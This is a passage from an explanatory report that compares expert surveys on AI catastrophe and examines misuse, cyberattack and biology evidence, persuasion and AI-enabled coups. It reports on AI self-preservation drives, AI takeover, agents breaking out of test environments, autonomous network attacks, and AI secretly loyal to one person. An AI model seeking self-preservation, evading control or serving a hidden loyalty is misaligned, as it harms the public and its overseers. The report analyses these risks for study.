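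The tie partly reflects how the researchers drew up the list. Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI: one hostile system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that accidentally learn to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%, so AI takeover, broadly defined, was well ahead in 2020. The other two scenarios were war and misuse. Power concentration did not have its own scenario, but misuse, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, included dictators using AI to entrench themselves.

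In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work polled the attendees, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so respondents could also have counted nuclear war or a natural pandemic. They also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

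The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into each of several problems than they do now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to automate over 90% of jobs. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

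These answers don't show that the field has changed its mind about AI takeover since 2020. Someone who thinks AI takeover is the most likely catastrophe may still want more work on human takeover because it is more neglected.

### Security and foreign policy specialists

Two American surveys ran at almost the same time in 2026 and produced very different lists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July, 87% of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. When they ranked the top threats from advanced AI, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% put automated disinformation there. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI each got 39%.

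*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) draws on 362 responses received between 30 April and 16 June, mostly from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The respondents' top concerns were job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which powerful AI companies gain influence over the bodies that should regulate them. Of the five risks compared here, these concerns are closest to automated capitalism and power concentration.

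The two groups were thinking about different things. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about threats to US national security, which brings foreign adversaries to mind. Brandt and Segal report their respondents' concerns in a discussion of whether domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI. Only 5% of those respondents believed they are.

| Who answered | When | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
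| 75 AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | How an AI-caused existential catastrophe would happen | No single scenario led |
| 1,345 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Concern each scenario deserves over 30 years | False information, 86% |
| 3,718 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | Their one worst worry | Malicious use, 10.6% |
| 272 risk specialists (Delphi study) | September–November 2025 | Up to three top concerns over five years | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
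| 59 leaders in existential-risk work | February 2026 | Which problems need more effort | Human takeover, 73% wanted more |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | May–June 2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| 111 US security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Top three threats to national security | Misuse by adversaries, 72% |
| 362 foreign policy specialists | April–June 2026 | Concerns about domestic institutions | Jobs, democracy, regulatory capture |

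### Who ends up in the sample

Self-selection can have a large effect, as answers from the audience at a public event at Harvard University show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment with those of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%. Self-selection probably explains much of this roughly tenfold gap, but not necessarily all of it. The Harvard question, adapted from Grace and colleagues, was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered.

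Critics raised a similar objection to the poll of summit attendees, pointing out that the organisers had invited people largely from one school of thought. One critic guessed that this school makes up about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also put on the reading list some memos by prominent members of the school urging more work on human takeover. One organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. This weakens the complaint about the memos but not the one about the guest list, which the organiser agreed was selective. The poll is good evidence of what this group wants, but not of what AI safety researchers in general want.

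Large surveys also have a selection problem. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4% of the people they had invited, and 81% of the respondents were men. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their worst worry (8% against 4%). With equal numbers of women and men, about 6% of respondents would have named bias, moving it from eighth place to fifth if the other shares had stayed the same.

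A person's line of work also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. In the 2020 survey, people in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to technical failures. Astral Codex Ten estimates the gap at around 10% against 15%. The evidence is mixed on whether academics worry less than people in industry. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), most participants saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research, and those with minimal concern were largely academics. But in the London survey, Karanam found that about the same share of people in universities and industry worried about existential risk, so that survey's low figure does not seem to result from surveying mostly academics.

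Age could affect views on power concentration. Among the foreign policy specialists who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of them expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to be concentrated in a few hands in 2035, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Brandt and Segal would probably have found a larger share expecting concentration if they had surveyed a younger group.

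### How the question changes the answer

The same people can rank risks differently when the question changes. O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers they surveyed a list of possible harms to tick, and the use of personal data without consent came in the top three, along with disinformation and cybercrime. When the same researchers wrote down their single worst worry, only 4% mentioned privacy, which tied for ninth place. Evidently, many consider the use of their data harmful but few consider it the worst harm.

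The security practitioners' answers are similarly puzzling, because they ranked misuse first but gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Most of them probably had something milder in mind than a full AI takeover, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, since it would be strange to rank anything above a takeover that likely. Most of the panel also evidently distinguishes losing control of an AI system from a catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87% gave at least a 10% chance to loss of control within ten years, but only one in four gave a chance that high to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050.

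Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving random groups of researchers different versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

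The second row cannot be more likely than the first, because any extinction that results from people losing control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances. Researchers nevertheless gave it a higher probability, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. A survey that describes takeover in vivid detail but misuse only in general terms could therefore push takeover up the ranking. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

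O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also point out that the organisation behind the series focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but argue that their guesses are still useful because they know the technology. An open question is useful for ranking risks because respondents aren't limited to the dangers the researchers thought of. But it can't show how far the second worry is behind the first, and a small chance of extinction may matter a great deal even if hardly anyone thinks of it first.

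Asking experts where to put more effort is different from asking what worries them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% of researchers rated the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, as very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Critics also found the summit poll's phrase "on the current margin" ambiguous. If total effort can grow, a respondent can consistently ask for more work on every risk. But if it is fixed, more work on human takeover requires less on something else, and the largest existing field is an obvious place to cut. The −0.14 for misaligned takeover could therefore come from people who consider it the gravest danger.

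The time horizon also affects the estimates. In the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' estimate for a catastrophe was ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030, where the Delphi study stops. Over longer periods the horizon seems to matter less. The median was 5% whether Grace and colleagues' question specified the next 100 years or set no time limit. Researchers given no limit may have been thinking of this century anyway, or those given one may have ignored it.

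### AI as a tool or as an agent

People who disagree about the risks may be imagining different kinds of AI. The LEAP panel asked the same experts about two kinds. If AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. If AI rivals or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the share rose to 67%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Because the same experts answered both times, the difference came from the AI they had to imagine, not from their values or professional backgrounds.

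AI researchers show a similar split. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their worst worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the worst worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes two outlooks behind such answers. "P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. People with the "controllable tool" outlook think that AI, like other software, has no goals of its own and can be switched off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook think advanced AI is more like a new species than a tool, and that it will develop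 drives to preserve itself and gain control.

The table shows average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
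| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and the other experts differ surprisingly little on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but much more on whether people could still switch it off. Their main disagreement about takeover may therefore be whether people can contain AI, rather than what goals it will have.

Field did not ask anyone to rank the five risks, but the two outlooks suggest different rankings. If AI is a tool, the danger depends on who uses it and for what, which points to misuse, power concentration and societal bias. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Takeover ranks higher if AI is an agent. Automated capitalism doesn't fit either outlook neatly, since it could arise even if every company's AI were an obedient tool.

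The outlooks are tendencies rather than two separate camps. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. People's outlooks can also change as AI improves. Only 27% of this sample thought that existing methods could produce AGI, but that share may have changed since Field published the results in January 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts on the LEAP panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over a period of nine months or less.

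### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical of catastrophic risk more because they don't know the research on it than because they reject its premises. The main example of an unfamiliar idea is *instrumental convergence*, which says that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee afterwards.

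In Field's results table, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

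Even this weak link might exist because worry leads people to the term. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, where they will soon come across the term, than people who think AI is just software. Field's data cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry came first, because respondents reported their knowledge and opinions in the same survey.

The choice of respondents could also produce the whole correlation. Field's sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Suppose 10 of 100 respondents are safety researchers who know the concept well and rate the "overstated" statement 1.6 on average. The other 90 mostly barely know the concept, and their average is 3.3 regardless of how much they know. With a spread of answers like Field's, the whole sample would show a correlation of roughly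 −0.2 to −0.3, even if learning the concept had never changed anyone's mind.

Other results in the survey also count against the explanation. Familiarity with the alignment problem, a much more basic idea, correlated at only −0.10 with calling the risks overstated. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so some must have accepted a central part of instrumental convergence without knowing the term well.

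Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or technology more generally, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If a lack of information were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had a clearer effect. The experiment was a weak test, though, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text. A semester-long course might have changed more minds.

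A sceptic could just as well argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, and those who were more familiar with Markov random fields, a fairly specialised technique, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, a little stronger than the one behind Field's argument.

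## Misuse of AI by people who intend harm

Weapons and cyberattacks topped the list of concerns in the Delphi study, and malicious use was the most common top concern among AI researchers in the London survey. Neither result shows how many of these experts were thinking of financial theft rather than mass death.

Misuse requires both a person who intends harm and an AI that does what that person asks. A user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules and then uses it to defraud someone is misusing it, because the AI does what the user wants. A doctor who injures a patient by trusting a faulty diagnostic tool meant no harm, so her mistake doesn't count as misuse. Rulers' use of AI to seize or keep power falls under power concentration.

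### From fraud to mass harm

Criminals who clone a voice or impersonate a company director usually steal from one victim at a time. Cybercrime losses already total billions of dollars a year, but thieves need solvent victims and working banks, so they have little interest in bringing society down. These crimes differ in kind from mass harm, which includes an engineered pandemic, sabotage that cuts off power or water for millions of people, and war.

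The one-in-five figure in the Delphi results covers purely financial catastrophes as well as deadly ones, so cybercrime could account for part of it even if nobody dies. Press reports sometimes blur the two. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, for example, summarised the figure as the chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions.

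War fits the definition of misuse only in part. Samuel Martin, who ranks war as the biggest threat, describes several ways AI could lead to a catastrophic one. New weapons could make the fighting deadlier, a race for advanced AI could convince governments that the winner will take everything, and automated command systems could miscalculate and escalate a crisis. A government that attacks with an AI-designed weapon is misusing AI, but a war that begins with a miscalculation doesn't fit the definition, because nobody chose it.

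### The argument from lowered barriers

The argument for ranking misuse first has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. A lack of skill and money has held them back.
3. AI lowers both barriers.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for this.
5. One successful attack is enough for a catastrophe.

A simple formula shows how the premises work together:

successful attacks per year = people who want mass harm × share of them able to try × chance that an attempt succeeds

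Suppose that 500 people in the world want to cause mass harm, 0.1% of them are able to try in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If AI raises the share who are able to try to 1%, the rate becomes one a decade. Defenders would have to cut the chance of success to 0.2% to offset this increase. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how AI could make successful attacks more frequent without making anyone more malicious. The argument fails if any of the three numbers is close enough to zero.

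History supports the first two premises. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. It then turned to nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

There is less evidence about intent today. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* mentions a study of terrorist groups that get around the safeguards on commercial chatbots to plan attacks. But someone who plans a bombing doesn't necessarily want a pandemic, and few groups have ever tried to kill on that scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

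### What AI can do in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence that AI reduces the skill and money needed to do harm. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

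AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

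| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the models did not refuse to attack. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker would have after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies', with fewer ways in but also less to search.

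The result therefore does not show whether the models could break into a real company from outside or stay hidden from its security staff. It is much stronger evidence of their skill, because both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. An attacker who can get a model to work like this no longer needs the skill to do the research themselves.

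The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, the harder task of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

These limits may not last long. AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, in hours of human expert work. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate the length grows about sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded the projection.

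### Attack against defence

The share of software flaws that attackers exploit has not grown so far, though one might expect it to if AI helped attackers much more than defenders. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026, about twice the total for 2025, and one of its researchers attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. But the exploited share stayed steady at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). For flaws that AI had discovered, it was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

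If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws still rises from about 670 to about 1,400. The percentage is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to register flaws. One flaw in widely used software can also do more damage than a thousand in obscure programs.

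In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the flood of newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) by Alexander Martin, a journalist at the news site The Record. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined cheap AI models with software originally built for authorised security testing, Martin wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). One such tool was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

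The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI let attackers take minutes to find old mistakes, such as a forgotten access key, that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. A count of newly published software flaws largely misses attacks like these. So far, they are better evidence that AI reduces the effort an attack takes than that it gives criminals new powers. The tools are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

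In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can give AI much more freedom than defenders can, which is one reason to expect defence to fall behind. An attack either works or doesn't, so the attacker's AI gets clear feedback, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad update can cut off the whole company's remote access, and it often gets no clear sign that a defence has worked. Someone has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

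Chismon's argument applies less to the companies that write the software, because they can test a fix before they release it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and notes that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a small hospital may take months to install one that a big bank will probably install within days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited.

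Defenders get a head start if they can use the strongest models before criminals can. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, limit that head start because safeguards that depend on controlling access don't reliably work for them. The Decoder reports that these models now match the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests in 2025. AISI cautions that its newer figures only cover progress up to February 2026, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models will match the large jumps made since.

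### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

When Axios reporters ask AI leaders in private what worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly, widely and quickly to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in July 2026, calls this plausible but not likely, so the leaders may be ranking risks by severity more than by probability. The article does not give the number of leaders asked, and people who build AI are not necessarily experts in laboratory work. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also warned publicly of AI-derived bioweapons, in an open letter that called for more safeguards.

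In the best direct test so far, AI helped less than the researchers had expected. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

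So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

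AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. The two studies suggest that AI supplies knowledge more easily than practical skill. If so, a lack of knowledge is less likely to stop attackers, but the difficulty of laboratory work remains a barrier.

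It is hard to judge how high that barrier is now. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The trial also tested only novices, while the people in Axios' scenario are state-backed or well resourced. Someone with a few years of training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help that person more. But Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain without attracting attention.

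In the invented example above, if 1.4 times as many people were able to try, there would be one successful attack about every 70 years instead of every 100. With 2.6 times as many, the upper end of the range, there would be one about every 38 years. Task success in a trial is only a rough guide to who could carry out an attack, but the calculation shows why even modest help could matter when a single success might kill millions.

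### Persuasion

AI can already outperform skilled people at persuasion in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text chats, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

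AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. That limit offers little protection against misuse, because propagandists and scammers would have no reason to slow the AI down.

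Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a limited supply of human workers has long constrained scammers and people who spread disinformation, and that AI helps remove this limit.

A real propagandist might be less persuasive. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, while a propagandist first has to get people to reply. The participants also gave their second rating as soon as the conversation ended, so these figures don't show whether the change lasted. And changing people's opinions on policy or getting them to give to charity is very different from recruiting them for violence, which would be a more direct route to mass harm.

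### Reasons to rank misuse lower

Few people want mass death, and most violent groups have reasons to avoid it. A pathogen infects friend and enemy alike, so a state that releases one endangers its own population, and a movement that wants territory or followers would lose both. The formula therefore starts with a small number of people. The counterargument is that this number has never been zero, and that the rarest attackers are also the hardest to deter because they don't care what happens afterwards.

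Misuse also gets more attention from established institutions than the other catastrophic risks do. Police forces, intelligence agencies and public health bodies all worked on terrorism, cybercrime and disease before modern AI existed. AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, with research on cyber, chemistry and biology, and the NCSC is building automated defences for government networks. This attention is a good reason to think an extra researcher might achieve more elsewhere, but a weaker reason to worry less about the harm itself, since the same officials are worried. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

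The best argument for ranking misuse below risks that could end in lock-in is probably that societies can usually recover from it. After a cyberattack, a company can restore its systems from backups, and a country that loses electricity for weeks keeps its engineers and most of its institutions. An attacker who only wants to destroy does not govern the survivors, so they can rebuild and change the rules. The loss would become permanent only if misuse killed an enormous share of humanity or led to some other disaster. Misuse therefore normally ranks below a successful AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship on irreversibility, but someone who ranks risks by deaths over the next decade could still put it first.

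The argument from recovery is weaker for biology, which may favour attackers more than computing does. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. After scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind COVID-19, the first widely used vaccines took most of a year to gain approval, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A pathogen also copies itself, so one release in one city could be enough to cause a widespread outbreak. Axios' scenario assumes a pathogen so novel that it goes undetected by existing surveillance until it has spread widely.

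People planning a biological attack need materials, equipment and time, and they cannot safely test whether a new pathogen would spread among people. A hacker, by contrast, can try thousands of attacks in a day and learn from each failure. Defenders can also prepare without knowing which pathogen is coming, by improving ventilation, stockpiling masks and monitoring sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. These measures take years to put in place, so the danger depends partly on whether countries finish them before AI can guide someone through the laboratory work.

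## Concentration of power in a few hands

Power concentration involves people who want to govern, or who become so rich that governments struggle to overrule them. The term covers both a company that dominates a market and a dictator with an automated army, so two experts who rank it high may be worried about very different things.

### Degrees of concentration

| Degree | What happens | What still limits the few |
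|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | A few companies control the best AI and take most of the profits | Laws, courts, customers and rivals |
| Capture of regulators | Those companies shape the rules that should restrain them | Elections, the press, other parts of government |
| Entrenched authoritarian rule | A government uses AI to watch and control its people so closely that they cannot remove it | Other states, and the soldiers and officials it still needs |
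| Seizure of a state | A small group uses AI to take over a government | Other states, and perhaps little else |

These don't have to happen in order, since a general could seize a state without ever owning a company.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is about an even more extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Nobody is close to that today. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world income. Even a successful coup in Washington would be only a step towards such a world, though a very large one if the United States also led in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only the moderate kind of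 concentration that has happened before.

Many of the written reasons from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel concern market dominance. One expert listed ways big companies could hold back new AI laboratories, such as controlling the supply of computing power, signing exclusive deals and suing over patents. That expert expected losses of up to $10 billion, which is "severe" on the study's scale but not catastrophic. Another worried that poor countries could fall behind rich ones that can use AI to decide and react faster.

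Other groups considered more extreme concentrations of power. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 judged a scenario in which authoritarian rulers control their populations, and the existential-risk leaders who wanted more work on human takeover meant people seizing control of a state or the world. None of these surveys asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is.

### What foreign policy specialists expect

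In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, Brandt and Segal came closest to asking who will hold power over AI. Respondents used a slider to predict how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. The result was 46% for a few actors and 54% for many, and only 10% chose a point near the middle.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps disagree about how AI will advance. One expects progress to keep coming from bigger models, more data and more computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI smaller and cheaper.

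Some of the split could also arise because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, doesn't define "actor". CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* describes today's AI world as bipolar, which is true if actors are countries. Someone counting companies would find more actors and might move the slider the other way while expecting the same future.

Brandt and Segal report that almost 70% of respondents believe AI labs will be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, but the question asked only which type of nonstate actor would gain the most leverage from AI. The alternatives to "frontier AI labs and large technology firms" were armed groups, civil society, criminal networks and "other". Labs could easily gain more leverage than those groups and still be unable to defy a government. On a separate question, 75% expected nonstate actors in general to gain leverage relative to states.

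The finding that regulatory capture is a top concern is also weaker than it sounds, because CFR offered four named answers when it asked where slow institutions would cause instability, and three of the four became the reported top concerns. The survey does show that these specialists, 84% of whom are based in North America, expect AI companies to gain influence, but it provides much less evidence about coups.

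Asked what would change their forecasts, more than 65% of respondents thought an open-source model as good as leading developers' models would spread the ability to build advanced AI, and more than 60% thought a government taking over a leading lab would concentrate it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Big projects need many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. In August 1991, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to save the Soviet system, but an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

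Some coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours mentions 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. Each garrison has to guess what the others will do, and nobody wants to die for a government that has already fallen. A plotter therefore needs a few people to act and many more to stay in their barracks. Afterwards he needs police, tax collectors and engineers to keep the country running. He also needs foreign powers to stay out. In Gabon in the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president, but French troops put him back within days.

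AI could help at each stage of a coup. Drones could replace the soldiers who carry it out, and fake messages could persuade the garrisons that resistance is pointless. AI systems could then do the work of officials who resign in protest. Replacing officials is probably the most important change, because a small group of soldiers can start a coup but needs officials to collect taxes and run the government afterward. If machines also did most of the paid work, a general strike would no longer be an effective way to resist.

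A regime like this might never end. AI could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. This possible permanence is the main reason to rank the extreme forms of power concentration above most kinds of misuse.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI makes coups easier. Leaders could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to them, developers could build AI that is secretly loyal to them, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

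AI could become openly loyal to a leader through an ordinary decision about the chain of command. For example, a head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally instead of the law. Anyone can see this and object, so the approach works best where courts and parliaments are already weak, or where AI has replaced many of the officials who would have objected.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty does its job normally and passes its tests, but serves one person's interests when it gets the chance. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. More advanced ones might also be easy to detect, because auditors can test a model in thousands of situations, study its internal workings and search its training data for anything odd. But auditors need access to the model and its data, and they may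 need their own AI that can inspect a far more capable one.

Exclusive access matters most if AI starts to speed up its own development. A developer whose AI can do the work of its researchers gets better AI, which does the research faster, and so on. This feedback is often called an *intelligence explosion*. If it is strong, a company that starts a few months ahead could end up with AI that no rival can match. It could then have the equivalent of millions of skilled workers planning strategy, designing weapons and hacking other people's systems. Nobody knows how strong the feedback will be. It could weaken because experiments still take time and computing power, and rivals would then catch up.

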